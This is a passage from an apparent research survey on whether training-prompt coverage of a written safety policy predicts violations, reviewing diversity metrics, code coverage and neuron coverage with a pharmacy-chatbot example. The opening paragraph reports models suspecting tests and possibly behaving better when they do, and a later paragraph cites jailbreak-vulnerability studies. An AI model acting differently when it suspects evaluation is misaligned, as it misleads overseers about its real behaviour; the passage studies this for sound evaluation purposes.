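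Models' ability to recognise tests adds another uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, held-out probes will underestimate its violation rate, and adding more probes of the same kind won't help. Probes based on actual customer requests may reduce the problem, and the pharmacy could also check a sample of real conversations after launch.

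### Why the audits can't connect coverage with violations

To test whether coverage predicts violations, a researcher needs the number of training prompts and the violation rate for each clause. Guo and Wolfe publish test results but not the training counts. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 on public web data, private datasets and synthetic data, then trained it further towards the values in the constitution, but it doesn't give the number of prompts per clause. Without these counts, outsiders can't compare violation rates between well-covered and poorly covered clauses.

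Comparing older and newer models doesn't solve this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had better safety prompts than Sonnet 4, but its starting model and training were also different. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* acknowledges that outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from training on the constitution, general improvements in training or models recognising the tests. OpenAI changed its policy after training the older models in its evaluation, so Guo and Wolfe expected some increase in compliance for that reason alone. Their results also show a seven-point gap between GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which suggests that reasoning before answering can affect compliance considerably.

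A developer with access to the counts could compare clauses within one model, which would hold the starting model and training method constant. Small probe sets would still obscure the relationship between a clause's number of training prompts and its violation rate. Suppose the true violation rates have a mean of 11 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across clauses, and their correlation with the number of training prompts is −0.6. With 2.6 probes per clause, random variation would shrink the expected correlation to about −0.3. With 60 probes per clause, it would be about −0.56.

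Developers often write extra training prompts for the clauses that models break most. Those clauses could then have both the most prompts and the highest violation rates, even if every added prompt helped. A developer who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the prompts did harm. More probes wouldn't prevent this mistake, but researchers can avoid it by withholding a clause's prompts and training again, because they then decide which clauses have prompts.

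## Whether similar metrics predict results in instruction tuning and software testing

A developer choosing between two prompt sets needs to know whether the one with higher coverage will produce a model with fewer policy violations. Researchers have tested whether similar metrics predict results in general instruction-following and software testing, but apparently not whether coverage of a written safety policy does.

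### What a test of prediction requires

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, set out the requirement for measures of data diversity. Take two training sets of similar size and quality, D₁ and D₂, and train the same base model on each to get M₁ and M₂. A measure f is useful if

f(D₁) > f(D₂) ⇒ Perf(M₁) > Perf(M₂)

where Perf is performance on benchmarks unlike the training data. To check this, researchers prepare many sets, train a model on each, and correlate the measure with performance.

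For a safety policy, coverage should correlate negatively with the violation rate. The pharmacy's developers could assemble 50 sets of 100 prompts that differ in coverage, calculate each set's coverage before training, and generate all the responses with the same teacher. They would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set and test every copy on the same probes from counter staff. Ten sets would be too few, because an observed correlation of −0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.86 to +0.19, compared with −0.68 to −0.26 for 50 sets. The developers should also record over-refusal, because otherwise a set whose responses are all refusals could appear best by having the lowest violation rate.

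Several other factors can produce or hide a correlation. Larger sets tend to have higher coverage and train better models, so the sets need to be the same size. Response quality also has to stay constant, because Anthropic's experiments showed that it can change the results considerably even when the prompts stay similar. Results from models that started with different safety training can't be pooled. A measure with an adjustable setting, such as the distance threshold τ, will seem more predictive than it is if the developers choose the setting that best fits their results. To avoid this, they can choose it using half of the sets and report the correlation for the other half.

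Models trained on the same data can also have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares how vulnerable models are to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts. Pairs of models from different runs of the same recipe had an average correlation of 0.811. Changing the safety data while keeping the run fixed made a bigger difference, lowering the correlation by 0.256 relative to pairs of runs with the same data. Nearly all of this drop came from one source of test prompts, WildJailbreak. On the other source, changing the data made slightly less difference than changing the run. The comparison involved only one alternative safety dataset, but it suggests that developers should train on each prompt set more than once and use test prompts from several sources.

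The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model's rate of harmful responses was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on a subset of BeaverTails.

### The nearest attempts in safety training

No published study appears to meet this standard for a written safety policy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares harmful rates across topics within one training set, so these rates can't show which of two sets is better.

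*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tests models trained with DPO on data subsets with controlled selections of dangerous topics and jailbreak styles. More variety reduced successful attacks in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. Attack success also varied much more between styles than between topics, so a coverage figure based only on topics would miss much of that variation.

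*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the number of models generating the fine-tuning data. Two Llama models produced fewer harmful outputs after training on data from several small models than on data from one. When larger models generated the data, using several sources could lead to more harmful outputs on jailbreak prompts than using one. The data was for general fine-tuning, and the number of sources is only loosely related to coverage of a policy. The mixed result matches the guard-model experiments of Feng and colleagues, in which more varied safety data improved detection of some unfamiliar failures and worsened it for others.

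Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, report a much more favourable result for a measure called Feature Activation Coverage. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features. One feature, for example, responds to questions about robbery and burglary. A language model judges which features are relevant to the task, and the measure is

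FAC = (relevant features active in the training set) / (relevant features active in a reference set)

One sample is enough to cover a feature, just as one prompt covers a clause when the minimum is one. FAC correlated at 0.95 with how well the trained models detected toxic text. Measures based on embeddings correlated weakly and inconsistently with the same scores.

The researchers also changed coverage directly. Filling 30 percent of the missing features gave a detection score of 45.6, and filling all of them gave 49.1. Scores also rose with coverage when the number of new samples stayed at 200, so a larger training set can't explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison with equal budgets, the score rose from 39.0 to 45.6 when they filled gaps between clusters of embeddings, to 50.6 when they used randomly chosen features, and to 62.6 when they used the missing relevant features. Weighting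 features by how often they appeared made little difference.

This gives some support to counting relevant items instead of measuring distances. For a safety policy, the clauses could serve as the features. But the score measures whether a model can label toxic text, and a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. The researchers also used the same detection task to compare thresholds for counting a feature as active, which could make the metric look better at the chosen threshold than it would on new data. The correlation was weaker for general instruction-following, at 0.72.

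### NovelSum

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on example instructions and responses so that it follows users' requests. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built many training sets of 10,000 samples each, mostly from a pool of 396,000. Some selection methods spread the samples over clusters or picked samples far from one another, while others repeated a few samples many times. The researchers used 53 sets with LLaMA-3-8B and 25 with Qwen-2.5-7B. They then compared 11 existing measures with a new one, NovelSum:

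NovelSum = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (1/rᵢⱼ)^α · σⱼ^β · dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between samples i and j, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank among the neighbours of i, where 1 is the nearest. The density σⱼ is one divided by the average distance from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. The main experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.5.

Suppose a sample has three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, all with a density of 1. They contribute 0.1, 0.25 and 0.27 to the score. The nearest neighbour accounts for 16 percent of the total, compared with 7 percent in a plain sum of distances, so near-duplicates lower the score more. Density raises the score in crowded regions. Where samples lie four times closer together, σ^0.5 doubles and each distance counts twice as much. That could suit the pharmacy's dosing questions, in which a few words can change the required response.

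The outcome was a combined score on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general helpfulness graded by GPT-4. The table gives the average of the ordinary and rank correlations with that score.

| Measure | What it captures | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | Distances weighted by rank and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition Entropy | Balance over 1,000 clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
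| Cluster Inertia | Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct samples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility Location | How close each pool item is to a selected sample | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of cosine distances | Average spread | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | Separation of close samples | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Type-token ratio | Variety of words within a sample | −0.27 | −0.30 |

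Facility Location, the metric most similar to nearest-neighbour coverage, lost almost all of its correlation when the model changed. The embeddings changed too, because each model produced its own. A developer therefore can't assume that a distance measure that works with one model will work with another.

NovelSum did well on both models, although the 0.97 may be somewhat too high. Almost half of the LLaMA sets contained deliberate repetition, including sets with a single sample repeated 10,000 times, and such extremes can inflate a correlation. But the paper's averages for the nine kinds of set without deliberate repetition still give rank correlations of 0.98 for LLaMA and 0.95 for Qwen, so the repetition doesn't explain NovelSum's result. Four of the nine come from single collections, whose responses may differ in quality. The other five, drawn from the combined pool, give 0.9 for LLaMA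 and 0.7 for Qwen, but five points are very few.

The correlation also depends on NovelSum's settings. Changing α from 1 to 2 lowered the LLaMA correlation to 0.81, and changing β from 0.5 to 1 lowered it to 0.76. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on the same LLaMA results, so the Qwen figure is probably a better guide to how well NovelSum would work elsewhere. Training on a set they selected with NovelSum gave a score of 1.55 on the combined benchmarks, compared with 1.32 for the best existing method, so deliberately raising the measure seems to help too.

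None of this work involved policy violations, so a model could do very well on both benchmarks and still reveal a neighbour's prescriptions. The researchers removed samples shorter than 256 tokens because these were often of poor quality and distorted the distances, whereas many safety prompts are a single sentence.

### Later tests of diversity measures

Later work has mostly tested other measures, with mixed results. In the fixed-size experiments of *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues had one model rewrite every response to keep quality similar. The best measure of the prompts had a correlation of only 0.42 with helpfulness scores, compared with 0.73 for average response length and 0.58 for the entropy of the words in the responses. Drawing 10,000 prompts from as many clusters as possible instead of as few as possible raised the score by only about two points out of 100. A measure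 of the prompts alone may miss much of what determines the result.

Jung and colleagues ran a larger test, with more than 300 training runs on sets of controlled size and quality. Their measure, G-Vendi, applies the Vendi score to gradients instead of embeddings. A gradient describes how training on an item would change a model's weights, and a small model with half a billion parameters was enough to calculate the gradients. G-Vendi had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks, both in mathematics and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations for the Vendi score on embeddings were 0.75 and 0.84. On tests similar to the training data, set size mattered more and diversity less.

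In one comparison, the researchers generated one set of mathematics problems from many example problems but few personas, and another from few examples but many personas. With 10,000 items each, the first set led to 55 percent of a reference model's performance and the second to 38 percent. G-Vendi was higher for the first set, but the Vendi score on embeddings was higher for the second. If the pharmacy relied on embeddings, it could similarly overrate the diversity of 60 dosing questions from 60 very different customers that all require the same comparison with the label.

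G-Vendi is the best available metric on which to model a safety experiment because it predicts performance on unfamiliar tests. But calculating its gradients requires the responses as well as the prompts, and those tests measure whether a model solves problems correctly, which is different from whether it follows a policy.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.973 between diversity and mathematics accuracy. That figure comes from only seven datasets, each generated from a different number of real training problems, so anything else that changed with that number could show a similar correlation. Outside language models, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues found in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) that image and metadata diversity measures that need no reference set had only limited correlations with performance,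 while measures of semantic diversity correlated more strongly.

### Code coverage and fault detection

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs, often counted in statements. A statement counts as covered if at least one test runs it, so the measure is similar to clause coverage with a minimum of one prompt per clause.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines. To measure effectiveness, they planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each suite detected. When they held the number of tests fixed, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but shouldn't be used as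 a quality target.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They studied hundreds of Java projects and found that coverage correlated with the detection of artificial faults. Statement coverage, the simplest measure, was the best predictor. However, they compared different projects, which is a different test from comparing equally large suites for one program, where coverage may vary much less.

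In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) challenged holding size fixed. They argue that size isn't a confounding variable, and that sorting suites into groups of equal size creates unrealistic comparisons. They propose accounting for size without manipulating it directly.

Both approaches are useful in safety training. If the pharmacy can use only 100 prompts, its developers should compare sets of 100. If they are deciding whether to add 20 prompts to fill gaps, the fair comparison is with adding 20 random prompts, because the set grows by the same amount either way.

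### Neuron coverage

Neural networks have few separate branches for a test to run, so Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as an alternative in *DeepXplore*. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) questioned its value in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* When they generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage, the resulting suites found fewer defects, and the inputs looked less natural.

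Supporters of the general idea responded with different measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) measures the distribution of a whole layer's outputs instead of counting single neurons, and reports better results at exposing errors. Researchers therefore disagree about which internal activity to measure as well as whether measuring it is useful. Feature Activation Coverage also counts internal activity, but includes only features judged relevant to the task, which may be one reason for its better results.

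### From finding faults to preventing them

Software tests find faults that a program already has, whereas training prompts are meant to prevent faults in the model. A test suite can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs, but a model may follow a policy clause that has no training prompts. A clause without prompts is therefore a reason to test the model on that clause, but it doesn't prove that the model is weak there.

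Adding a test also leaves the program unchanged, while adding training prompts changes the model and can make it worse, for example by causing over-refusal. Evidence from software testing therefore can't show how much coverage a developer should aim for in a training set.

The software findings apply more directly to the held-out probes, since both probes and software tests look for existing faults. The pharmacy needs some probes for every clause to find violations of that clause, but probes that cover all five clauses won't necessarily find most violations.
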